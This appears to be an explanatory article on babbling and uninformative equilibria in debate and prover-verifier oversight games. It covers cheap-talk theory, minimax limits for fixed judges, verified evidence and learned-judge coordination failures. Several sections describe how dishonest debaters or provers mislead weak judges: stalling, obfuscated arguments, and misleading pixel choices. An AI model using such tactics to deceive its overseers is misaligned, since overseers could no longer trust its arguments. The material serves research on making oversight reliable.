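# Babbling and uninformative equilibria in debate and prover–verifier games with learned judges

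## What is a babbling equilibrium, and what is an oversight game?

A babbling equilibrium is an outcome of a communication game in which the speaker's messages are unrelated to the truth, the listener ignores them, and neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Economists have studied the idea since the early 1980s, usually with one informed adviser and one uninformed decision-maker. Several proposals for supervising AI use an oversight game, in which a strong AI system, or two in opposition, argues before a weaker judge so that the judge can answer questions it could not answer alone. If such a game has a babbling equilibrium, training could end with arguments that carry no information and a judge that has rightly learnt to ignore them.

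A fixed judge responds to messages the same way throughout the AI systems' training, whereas a learned judge is itself a player: it trains alongside the AI systems, and each side adapts to the other. The economic theory assumes a listener of the learned kind, who always responds as well as possible to how the speaker actually talks.

### The sender–receiver game

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender observes the state of the world, *t*, a number between 0 and 1. The receiver knows only how likely the various states are (the prior). The sender chooses a message, *m*, and the receiver, who sees the message but not the state, takes an action, *a*. The action and the state determine each player's payoff.

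Cheap talk consists of messages that do not directly affect the sender's or receiver's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching notes, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes the model from related ones by three further features. The receiver cannot commit in advance to how it will respond to messages, the sender cannot commit in advance to what it will disclose in each state, and the same messages are available in every state, so a liar can say anything an honest sender can.

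In the version that textbooks use most, the receiver wants the action to match the state and the sender wants it a little higher:

$$u_R = -(a - t)^2, \qquad u_S = -(a - t - b)^2.$$

The number *b* measures the conflict of interest. Full honesty fails for any positive *b*, because a receiver who took reports at face value would invite the sender to add *b* to every one of them. What can survive is vagueness. The sender divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval the state lies in, and the receiver plays the average of that interval. Take *b* = 1/20, with all states equally likely. The game then has three equilibrium outcomes:

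| Intervals the sender distinguishes | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (babbling) | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0 to 0.4; 0.4 to 1 | 0.2; 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 0.07; 0.3; 0.73 | 0.016 |

At each cut-point, the sender is indifferent between the two neighboring reports. A sender at *t* = 0.4 wants the action 0.45, which is equally far from the actions 0.2 and 0.7. Senders below 0.4 prefer the lower report, and senders above it prefer the higher one. An equilibrium with *N* intervals exists only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. This allows up to three intervals at *b* = 1/20 but only one when *b* is 1/4 or more, so babbling is then the only equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

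### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose the sender picks its message in the same way whatever the state, say by rolling a die.
2. The message then tells the receiver nothing, and Bayes' rule leaves its belief at the prior. The action that was best before the message is still best after it, whichever message arrives, so the receiver may as well take that action every time.
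3. Since every message now leads to the same action, and messages do not enter the payoffs, the sender earns the same whatever it sends. Rolling the die is as good as anything else.

The argument holds whatever the sender wants. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, concludes that communication can break down completely even when the two parties have identical interests. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) observes that revealing nothing is always an equilibrium, so the computational problem is to find a good equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium.

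Suppose the answer to a yes/no question is yes with probability 0.7, the sender knows the answer, and both parties earn 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the sender reports honestly and the receiver repeats the report, the verdict is always right. If the sender babbles, the receiver does best by always saying yes, which is right 70% of the time, so babbling lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points. The 70% is the blind baseline, the accuracy of a judge that sees the question but not the messages.

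Neither party can escape the babbling equilibrium alone. If the sender starts telling the truth, the receiver still says yes to everything, and accuracy stays at 70%. If the receiver starts believing the messages instead, it does worse, with accuracy falling to 50% if the sender has been saying "yes" and "no" equally often at random.

Here, at least, honest reporting is also an equilibrium. It stops being one when the sender is a persuader, a party whose reward depends on getting a given verdict, true or not. Suppose the sender earns 1 whenever the verdict is yes. If one message produced a yes more often than another, the sender would use it in every state, so it would carry no information. Sobel gives the example of job applicants who can make any claim about their ability without penalty. They all make whichever claim brings the highest wage, and all get the same wage. Cheap talk from a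 persuader therefore can't raise the receiver's accuracy above the blind baseline when there are only two possible verdicts. The conclusion is weaker when the receiver has more options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale, but who can credibly say which good is better because either statement serves the seller equally well.

Babbling remains an equilibrium even under a stricter definition that rules out many other bad equilibria by requiring the receiver to respond reasonably to every message. A Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone, has no such requirement for off-path messages, meaning those the sender never sends in that equilibrium. The receiver's planned reaction to them can be absurd because it never affects the receiver's payoff. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the receiver to hold some belief about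 the state after every message, including those never sent, and to act as well as possible given that belief. For messages that are sent, the belief must follow from Bayes' rule.

Babbling passes the stricter test. The sender can randomize over all available messages, so that no message is off-path and Bayes' rule keeps every belief at the prior. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) extends the point to every cheap-talk equilibrium outcome. Each can arise from strategies that use every message, so restrictions on beliefs after unexpected messages rule none of them out. Such restrictions do matter when messages are costly. In the standard model of education as a signal of ability, they reduce a continuum of equilibria to one.

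### Debate and the prover–verifier game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

The prover–verifier game has a single speaker. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, pair a strong, untrusted prover with a weak, trusted verifier. The verifier's task is to answer a yes/no question correctly. The prover's task is to make it answer yes, whatever the truth. Writing *x* for the input, *z* for the prover's message and *y* for the correct answer, the losses that the two sides minimise are the averages of

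$$\text{verifier: } -\log p_v(y \mid x, z), \qquad \text{prover: } -\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z),$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The interests of the two coincide when the true answer is yes and clash when it is no. One of the tasks that Anil and colleagues used makes this concrete. The question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign, the verifier can look at only part of the image, and the prover's message can direct it to a spot. A prover with a real plus to show will point at it. A prover without one can only point at whatever patch looks most like a plus.

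The prover here is a persuader in the exact sense above, and so is each debater, since it wants its own side to win regardless of the truth. If their messages were only cheap talk, a prover could teach the verifier nothing. Irving and colleagues concede a corresponding limit for debate, noting that if nobody ever reveals a tossed coin, there is no useful debate about how it landed. These games might still inform the judge because some messages are verifiable, meaning that a party can send them only if something is true, or that the judge can check whether they are true, as with the location of the plus. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a certain level of skill by playing but cannot prove that it goes no higher.

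When messages can be verified, a receiver that gets a valid proof of yes has to believe yes, even if it never expected a proof. But the persuader still needs a motive to send one. In the example with a 0.7 chance of yes and a bare yes/no verdict, a receiver that hears nothing already says yes, so the persuader can stay silent and accuracy stays at 70%. If the chance of yes is 0.3 instead, a receiver that hears nothing says no. The persuader then sends a proof whenever one exists, silence comes to mean no, and accuracy rises to 100%. The loss above supplies a motive in both cases, because it rewards the persuader for raising the receiver's probability of yes from 0.7 to 1 as well as for turning a no into a yes.

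Even then, the Nash equilibrium concept alone does not rule out the bad outcome. Anil and colleagues point out that when both sides choose their strategies at once, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. They call this a coordination problem, since neither side can adopt a method of proof by itself.

### What counts as success

Two properties from the theory of interactive proofs describe the verifier that one would like to have. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. With *f*(*x*) for the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), *p* for a prover's strategy and *v* for the verifier's, the conditions of Anil and colleagues read:

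- Completeness: there is a *p* such that *v*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*.
- Soundness: for every *p* and every *x*, if *v*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = 1 then *f*(*x*) = 1.

Neither soundness nor completeness is useful without the other. A verifier that rejects every claim is perfectly sound. The babbling receiver in the 70% example is complete, but only because it accepts every claim, true or false.

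Nash equilibrium treats the players as choosing their strategies simultaneously. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will respond optimally. When the verifier leads, it picks *v* to minimise its own loss given the prover's best reply to *v*, whereas under Nash it takes the prover's strategy as given. In the earlier example, the sender and receiver both earn 1 for a correct verdict. If the receiver could commit to repeating the sender's message, the sender's best reply would be honesty, and the receiver would be right 100% of the time. So babbling, though a Nash equilibrium, is not an equilibrium when the receiver leads. Anil and colleagues distinguish eight orders of play by who moves first and who knows the question by then, and only some of these have useful equilibria.

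Informativeness needs a measure as well. Let *Y* be the truth, *M* the messages and *X* what the judge already has. The messages are informative to the extent of the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; M \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, M),$$

where *H* is entropy, the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. In the 70% example the judge starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty; honest reporting removes all of it and babbling none. The conditioning on *X* matters in practice. A debater that eloquently repeats a passage the judge has already read says something true and adds nothing.

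Messages can also carry information without making the judge's verdict more accurate. Suppose one message puts the probability of yes at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.8, and each occurs half the time. The messages carry about 0.03 bits of information, but the best verdict is yes after either one, so accuracy stays at 70%. An *uninformative equilibrium* is any equilibrium in which the judge's verdict is no more accurate than it would be without the messages. The term is broader than *babbling equilibrium* and includes this example, which is not babbling.

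When a judge lacks computing power rather than data, *X* has to stand for what the judge can work out from the input with its own resources. Anil and colleagues assume that the answer is a fixed function of the input, as it is for any question in mathematics. If *X* were the input itself, the formula would leave no uncertainty for a message to remove, even though the judge might be unable to work out the answer. An experimenter can rarely compute what a judge can work out, so the comparison with the blind baseline is the workable substitute.

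### Three kinds of remedy

Remedies for uninformative play differ in how much they achieve, and a claim to have "solved" babbling may mean any of three things.

The strongest approach is to *exclude* the uninformative equilibrium by changing the game so that it no longer exists. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds to the Crawford–Sobel model a second channel on which misreporting is costly. With a further restriction on what the receiver may infer from deviations, even a slight cost eliminates babbling, unless babbling was the only equilibrium of the original cheap-talk game.

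A designer may instead leave the uninformative equilibrium in place and make an informative one yield higher payoffs. This is already true in the table above, where the receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.016 as the reports get finer, and the sender's falls by the same amount. But Chen and colleagues do not find higher average payoffs a compelling reason to expect players to end up at the informative equilibrium, because a sender that knows the state may prefer the uninformative one. With *b* = 1/20, for example, a sender at *t* = 0.45 gets exactly its favourite action, 0.5, when everybody babbles.

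To *destabilise* the equilibrium is to arrange training so that it moves away from the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium still exists and a system exactly on it would stay there. The nearest equivalent in economics is the study of evolving populations of players, which Chen and colleagues judge to have only limited power to select among cheap-talk equilibria when interests conflict. Even with common interests, the way verdicts are scored matters. In the 70% example, suppose the sender's "no" becomes slightly correlated with the truth by chance. A receiver that can only answer yes or no should keep ignoring the message until the sender is more than 7/3 times as likely to say "no" when the answer is no as when it is yes. Until then, the sender gains nothing by becoming clearer. A receiver that states a probability and is scored on accuracy should adjust its estimate in response to even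 a slight correlation, and a sender with the same score then gains by strengthening that correlation.

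## When can debate before a fixed judge still be uninformative?

Babbling can be an equilibrium in cheap talk because the listener can ignore the speaker. A fixed judge can't start ignoring the debaters, no matter how often their messages have proved worthless. Strict babbling is therefore usually not an equilibrium here, since a debater that sent random messages would lose to one that sent persuasive ones. The verdict can still be unrelated to the truth, but for a different reason.

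When the judge is fixed, only the debaters make choices. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat the judge as a parameter of the game, not a player. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so the game is two-player and zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, every such game with finitely many strategies has a *value*, a payoff that one player can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding. Every Nash equilibrium yields this payoff. If debater A defends one answer and debater B the other, the value is the probability that the judge sides with A when both argue as well as they can.

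Debate before a fixed judge therefore does not have a mix of good and bad equilibria, as cheap talk does. If the debaters know the truth, all equilibria under a given judge and set of rules produce equally accurate verdicts.

### A limit from the minimax theorem

The following limit is derived from the minimax theorem, not from experiments. Suppose each debater is assigned an answer to defend and both know which answer is true. Suppose also that the same messages are available whichever answer is true, and that the judge reacts the same way to any exchange of messages in both cases.

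1. Each debater's chance of winning then depends only on the messages.
2. The table of winning chances when A's answer is true is therefore identical to the table when B's answer is true. It is the same game, with the same value *v*.
3. The debaters know which case they are in, so an equilibrium of the whole must be an equilibrium in each case. The judge sides with A with probability *v* when A is right, and with probability *v* when A is wrong.

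A small example shows how bad this can be. Each debater chooses one of two messages, and both send their choice at the same time. The table gives the probability that the judge sides with A.

| | B's first message | B's second message |
|---|---|---|
| A's first message | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A's second message | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both debaters do best to randomize their messages. If A sends its first message 4/9 of the time, it wins with probability 0.511 whatever B does. If B sends its own first message 2/9 of the time, A cannot do better than that. If A's side is the true one in 70% of debates, the judge is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.489 = 0.504. A judge that ignored the debate and always chose A would be right 70% of the time.

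This judge is far from indifferent to what it hears, since the messages move it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. The debaters' efforts simply cancel out in a way that has nothing to do with who is right. In general, if A's side is true with probability π, accuracy is

$$\pi v + (1-\pi)(1-v).$$

This is a weighted average of π and 1 − π, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the blind baseline. Changing the speaking order doesn't raise accuracy to that baseline, which is 70% here. If A speaks first and B can reply, the value falls to 0.4 and accuracy to 46%. If B speaks first, the value rises to 0.6 and accuracy to 54%.

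The limit holds even if only one debater knows the truth, because that debater can secure at least its share of the value in each case, and its opponent can stop it from getting more on average. If neither knows the truth, the limit can fail. Suppose each debater privately sees the result of their own fair coin toss, A's side is right exactly when the coins match, and the judge sides with A exactly when the two messages match. If both report their coins, the verdict is always right. Neither gains by lying, because each considers the other's report equally likely to be heads or tails.

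The assignment of sides also matters. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose which answer to defend, so the limit applies to which debater wins, not to which answer wins. If the judge tossed a coin between the debaters, neither could improve its chance of winning by changing its answer, so it would be an equilibrium for both to give the true answer or for both to give the same false answer.

### Competitive debate and the judge's prior accuracy

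Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, reach a similar conclusion about language models that debate whether another model's response contains an error. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. The result is Proposition 2.4 in the revised version. Let *Y* be the truth (error or no error), *X*₀ the reasoning that the two debaters produced before the debate, and *R*₀ the lowest error rate that a judge could achieve from *X*₀ alone. The proposition is that

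$$V = \min_J \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}(J)} P\big(J(X_0, M_e) \neq Y\big) = R_0.$$

A designer picks the judge's decision rule *J*. The debaters then play an equilibrium *e* of the zero-sum game that *J* creates, producing the transcript *M*ₑ. If there are several equilibria, *J* is evaluated by the one with the most errors. So even the best rule can't guarantee fewer errors than the judge would make without the debate.

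The proof first shows that *V* is at most *R*₀, because the designer can always choose a rule that ignores the transcript, which gives an error rate of *R*₀ whatever the debaters do. To show that *V* is also at least *R*₀, Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that debaters of unlimited ability will each present the most useful evidence they can for their own answer. They conclude that optimal messages are independent of *Y* given *X*₀. The transcript would then not change the judge's beliefs, and no rule could achieve an error rate below *R*₀.

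The second half of the proof depends entirely on that independence, which is asserted but not derived. A debater's wish to win does not make its messages independent of the truth. The proof requires the previous section's assumption that, given *X*₀, the available messages and the judge's reactions are the same whichever answer is true. The debaters can then use the same mixture of messages in both cases, and this is an equilibrium for every rule the designer might pick. The result follows because each rule is evaluated by its worst equilibrium.

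Without the assumption, the proposition is false. Suppose that A is right 70% of the time, and that B may have a document that the judge can recognise as genuine. B has it with probability 0.8 when B is right and 0.2 when B is wrong. A judge who sides with B exactly when B produces the document is right 80% of the time, even though both debaters care only about winning. This example is compatible with a limit on how far any message can shift the judge's log-odds, which Chen, Niu and colleagues assume. Such a limit rules out conclusive proof, but the document changes the odds by a factor of only four.

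The proposition also does not predict that debate will do harm, since an ideal judge could always fall back on *R*₀. Chen, Niu and colleagues found that competitive debate often did worse than a single model in their experiments. They attribute this to imperfect judges and therefore proposed a collaborative protocol. The judge who drops from 70% to 50.4% in the example above is imperfect in this way.

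### Letting the truth into the game

For a debate to inform a fixed judge, the truth has to affect either what the debaters can say or how the judge responds. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters see the state of the world, but the arguments they may make depend only on the question, the answers and earlier arguments. The world affects the payoffs only through an "experiment" that the judge performs at the end, which reveals something about the world. Without it, the payoffs would be the same in every world.

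*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticizes some formal models of debate for needing to observe the state that is supposed to be unobserved. The minimax argument shows why this requirement is hard to drop entirely. If the state does not affect what the judge observes directly or constrain the debaters, two informed debaters will produce the same verdict in every state.

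Verified quotations are one such trace. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point to experiments in which debaters who have read a long article argue before the judge with short quotations from it. If software checks that each quotation appears in the article, debaters can't use invented ones. In the numerical example, suppose the article contains a certain sentence only when A is right, and that quoting it makes the judge side with A with probability 0.95 whatever B says. Accuracy then rises from 50.4% to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.489, or 81%.

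The judge must also give the evidence enough weight. If the quotation persuaded the judge with probability only 0.7, accuracy would be 64%, still below the 70% baseline. That probability must be at least 0.79 for debate to improve on the baseline.

A debate can inform the judge even when the evidence is inconclusive or the judge doesn't understand it. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies games in which the true scenario determines which moves each debater has, and the designer chooses the rule that picks the winner. The idea is that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. A politician listening to two economists might set up the debate to gauge how many examples each had to choose from.

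Irving and colleagues tested debate with revealed evidence on images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy, and then kept the judge fixed. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could pick pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. A search algorithm chose both debaters' moves to approximate optimal play.

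The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the scoring gave the liar the win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels and 85.2% after debate. The random-pixel and debate figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge picks among ten digits when the pixels are random and between two in the debate. A judge who ignored the pixels and guessed between the two claims would be right half the time, so the debates were clearly informative. The debates were less informative when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest debater's win rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

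The failures show how much the outcome depends on which messages the honest debater can send. Dishonest debaters succeeded mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels. Under that rule, an honest debater could not refute a false 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

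They also deliberately did not train the judge alongside the debaters, because that would have required the correct answers, which debate is meant to work without.

A claim that nobody checks can also carry information if the opponent could have had it checked. Irving and colleagues built a version for people, who argue in words about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and each debater may reveal only one pixel per game. One pixel is almost no evidence by itself, but the researchers found lying extremely difficult in informal play. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and it isn't, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he in effect admits that she is right.

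### True evidence that settles nothing

A debate can be uninformative even when its messages are verified. Kovařík and Carey study this in a simplified game called *feature debate*, where the world is a long list of features and each debater reveals *N* of them. The game excludes lies because an opponent could expose any lie and the judge could penalise it. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but draws no conclusions from what a debater chose to withhold.

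If the answer depends on at most *N* features, optimal debate always reaches the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on one more, the worst-case error can be the maximum possible, and the average error can be 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the simplest case, there are two switches, each on or off with equal probability, and the debaters argue over whether exactly one is on. Each debater can reveal one feature of the world. Knowing one switch's position leaves the answer at even odds, and the debater on the wrong side will reveal something irrelevant instead of the other switch. The judge ends at 50%, where it began, though everything it heard was true. If the debaters can answer with probabilities, their only optimal answer is 1/2.

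The judge's rule is at fault here as well as the evidence. A different fixed judge could work out the answer if both switches are revealed, and otherwise side with whichever debater revealed a switch. The honest debater would then always win. If it speaks first, it reveals one switch, and its opponent can either reveal the other and complete the proof or say something irrelevant and lose. If it speaks second, it either completes the proof or is the only one to have revealed a switch.

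Other questions favour one side from the start. To prove that ten switches are all on, a debater has to reveal all ten, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. With five turns each, the honest debater can raise the judge's belief in the claim only from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32, so the judge will still reject it even if it is true. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a point that looks fatal but has a good answer, which the honest debater must use one or more turns to give.

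Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a debate can be uninformative even when speaking last brings no advantage, as happens with the two switches and Kovařík and Carey's judge.

### When the judge lacks computation, not data

Irving and colleagues' theoretical case for debate concerns a judge who has all the relevant data but not the time to work through it. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P alone, but a suitably chosen judge can answer any question in PSPACE when it hears optimal debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes,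 and it is believed to be much larger than P.

Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose that Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six.

1. Alice must state how many lie below 8 and how many from 8 to 15. The true numbers are four and two. To reach seven she has to misstate at least one, so she says four and three.
2. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice must now divide her three between the ranges 8 to 11 and 12 to 15, which in fact contain one prime each. She says one and two.
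3. Bob challenges 12 to 15. Alice says that there is one prime in 12 to 13, which is true, and one in 14 to 15, which is false.
4. Bob challenges 14 to 15, and Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15. The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it isn't, and Bob wins.

The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Each further round doubles the range the debate can cover, so twenty rounds can cover about a million numbers. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false statement to challenge.

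The minimax limit doesn't apply to the question of how many primes lie below 16, because the question alone determines the answer. When the answer depends on a hidden coin, the same question can have either answer, and the debaters face the same game in both cases. Here, only a different question could have a different answer, and the judge's check at the end can come out differently for that question.

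This escape works only if the judge can perform the final check. A judge who can't tell whether 15 is prime and goes by Alice's confidence will react the same way to a true claim and a false one, so debate before such a judge is no better than cheap talk. The theorem establishes only that a suitable judge exists. Whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge.

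Bob also has to be able to find the lie. If he can't count the primes in a range, he doesn't know which half to challenge. Alice can put her error in just one half at each step, so if Bob guesses, his chance of following it to the end is 1/16 after four steps and about one in a million after twenty. If he picks the wrong half at any step, the judge ends up checking a true statement and rules for Alice, much as it would if her original claim had been true.

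This is a simple form of the *obfuscated arguments* problem. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Barnes (2020) showed that this problem makes the earlier protocols fail when the debaters are equally powerful but have limited computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols for debaters with such limits. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, their honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The judge consults human judgement a constant number of times, however long the computation is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a related protocol that does this by having one debater make claims about successive steps of a computation until the other disputes one. The judge then settles only that claim.

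*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for every problem that debate can decide, the number of places the judge has to inspect grows at most logarithmically with the problem's size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a protocol to meet two conditions, which adapt completeness and soundness to debate. If the answer is yes, the honest debater for yes must win with probability at least *c* > 1/2 against any opponent. If the answer is no, the honest debater for no must limit any opponent's probability of winning to at most *s* < 1/2.

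The payoff a debater can guarantee bounds the game's value, and by the minimax theorem every equilibrium yields that value. So in every equilibrium, the judge outputs yes with probability at least *c* when the answer is yes and at most *s* when it is no. If *c* and 1 − *s* are both above the blind baseline, and the debaters are capable of the honest strategies, the protocol has no uninformative equilibria. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extends the approach to a broader class of problems and sets a similar standard, under which a protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

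### Measuring information for a limited judge

Ordinary mutual information is zero whenever the question fixes the answer, so it doesn't register what such a debate achieves.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to do. They start with a *predictive family* 𝒱, the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. Each rule *f* turns an input *x* into a probability for every possible answer. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best rule in the family:

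$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information in *X* is the amount by which seeing *X* lowers this uncertainty. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, it equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, though it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. The encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but a reader who can't break the encryption learns almost nothing from the encrypted text.

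For debate, the relevant quantity is what the transcript *M* adds for a judge who already has the question. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the conditional form:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(M \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, M).$$

Suppose the judge has to say whether a number is prime. Half the numbers are prime, the rest are products of two large primes, and the judge can multiply but not factor, so it begins with one bit of uncertainty. If a debater shows it that 8,051 is 83 × 97, it can confirm that 8,051 is not prime. If the debaters can factor every composite number, the judge can infer that a number is prime when neither offers a factorisation. The debate supplies one bit of usable information, whereas the ordinary measure of information gives zero.

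Hewitt and colleagues developed their version to find out what the internal layers of a language model represent, but it can also be applied to debate. An evaluator trains two predictors from the same family, one on the question with a blank in place of the transcript and one on the question with the transcript, and compares their losses on new examples. Both predictors need the question because, if the second had only the transcript, a debate that supplied just the missing step of an argument would look less informative than the question itself.

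The choice of family matters because the estimate applies to people only to the extent that the trained predictors resemble them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another measure for observers with limited computation, the amount of structure they can extract from data. This measure does not depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so it is less suited to assessing whether a debate helped with a verdict.

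Xu and colleagues also require every predictive family to allow *optional ignorance*, meaning that the observer can disregard the input and predict as if it had not seen it. This ensures that usable information is never negative. A fixed judge cannot choose to ignore the transcript. In the example with two messages each, the transcripts contain no usable information, so the best possible judge would stay at 70%, while the fixed judge drops to 50.4%. Usable information measures how much a judge of given ability could gain from a debate, so we also need to compare a particular judge with the blind baseline to see whether it gains or loses.

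## What changes when the judge is trained together with the debaters?

A learned judge is another player with its own loss to minimise. The debaters' payoffs may still add up to a constant, but the total is no longer constant once the judge's payoff is included. The minimax theorem then no longer guarantees that every equilibrium has the same value, so good and bad equilibria can coexist, as they do in cheap talk.

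Suppose debater A is right in 70% of debates. When debater B is right, and only then, B has a document that the judge can recognise as genuine. B can show the document or stay silent.

| | Judge always sides with A, B stays silent | Judge sides with B when B shows the document, B shows it whenever possible |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 100% |
| A's chance of winning | 100% | 70% |
| B's chance of winning | 0% | 30% |

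Both columns show Nash equilibria. In the left one, B gains nothing by showing the document, because the judge would side with A anyway. The judge gains nothing by changing its rule, because it never sees a document and A is more likely to be right when B is silent.

Theories of training in debate mostly avoid this situation by not making the judge a player in the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* relies on standard methods for finding Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games. Under its assumptions, a developer can tell from one debater's average payoff whether training has succeeded. With a learned judge, a high payoff can mean that training has failed, since A wins most often in the equilibrium where the judge learns nothing. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), earlier models of learning in repeated debate assume that the equilibrium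 answer is correct and fix the payoffs, so the debaters never have to learn how the judge responds. Its own model has the debaters learn from a verifier's feedback, but that verifier already validates the truth.

### Why ignoring the debaters is an equilibrium

The babbling proof for one sender extends to any number of provers or debaters. Let *X* be what the judge already has, *Y* the truth and *M* all the messages. The judge chooses a rule *v*(*X*, *M*) to minimise its expected loss. Each prover's payoff may depend on the verdict, the question and the truth, but not on the messages themselves.

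1. Let *v*₀(*X*) be the best verdict for a judge that sees only *X*. Suppose the judge gives this verdict whatever messages arrive.
2. Suppose each prover chooses its messages without regard to anything it knows about the truth. Sending a blank every time will do.
3. The messages then tell the judge nothing, so P(*Y* | *X*, *M*) = P(*Y* | *X*). The best verdict is still *v*₀(*X*), and the judge cannot improve on it.
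4. The verdict is *v*₀(*X*) whatever a prover sends, so every strategy earns that prover the same payoff, and it has no reason to change.

As with a single sender, the proof holds whatever the provers' rewards are, so they may be opponents or partners. Adding provers does not help either. Even if all of them switched to honest argument at once, the verdict would stay the same, and it can change only if the judge changes too. The proof also covers a judge that lacks computing power rather than data, since receiving the same blank message for every question does not help it compute the answer.

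Chen, Niu and colleagues gave the designer the fallback of ignoring the transcript. When the judge is trained together with the debaters, ignoring the transcript is the judge's half of a babbling equilibrium, which can arise without anyone choosing it.

### The coordination problem

Anil and colleagues prove that when the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the question, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But some Nash equilibria are not complete and sound, because the verifier may ignore the prover, which they call the coordination problem.

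The simplest of their tasks, the *binary erasure channel*, shows what keeps the two sides stuck. The input is a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the prover receives it. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers 1. It can send either the bit's true value or a blank. In the good protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier answers 1 only if it receives "1".

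Now suppose the prover always sends a blank and the verifier assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, whatever it receives. Each side has an average log loss of 0.69. If the prover alone starts sending "1" when the bit is 1, the verifier still assigns 0.5, and the prover's loss doesn't change. If the verifier alone adopts the good protocol, it treats every blank as a 0. With its confidence capped at 99%, its average loss rises to 2.31, because the bit is 1 for half of those blanks.

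The verifier could make a smaller change without lowering its payoff. It could keep answering 0.5 for blanks but believe the token "1" if it ever arrived. The prover would then have an incentive to send the token whenever the bit was 1, and a blank would come to mean 0. But the verifier has no incentive to make even this change, because the prover currently never sends the token, so believing it and ignoring it give the same payoff.

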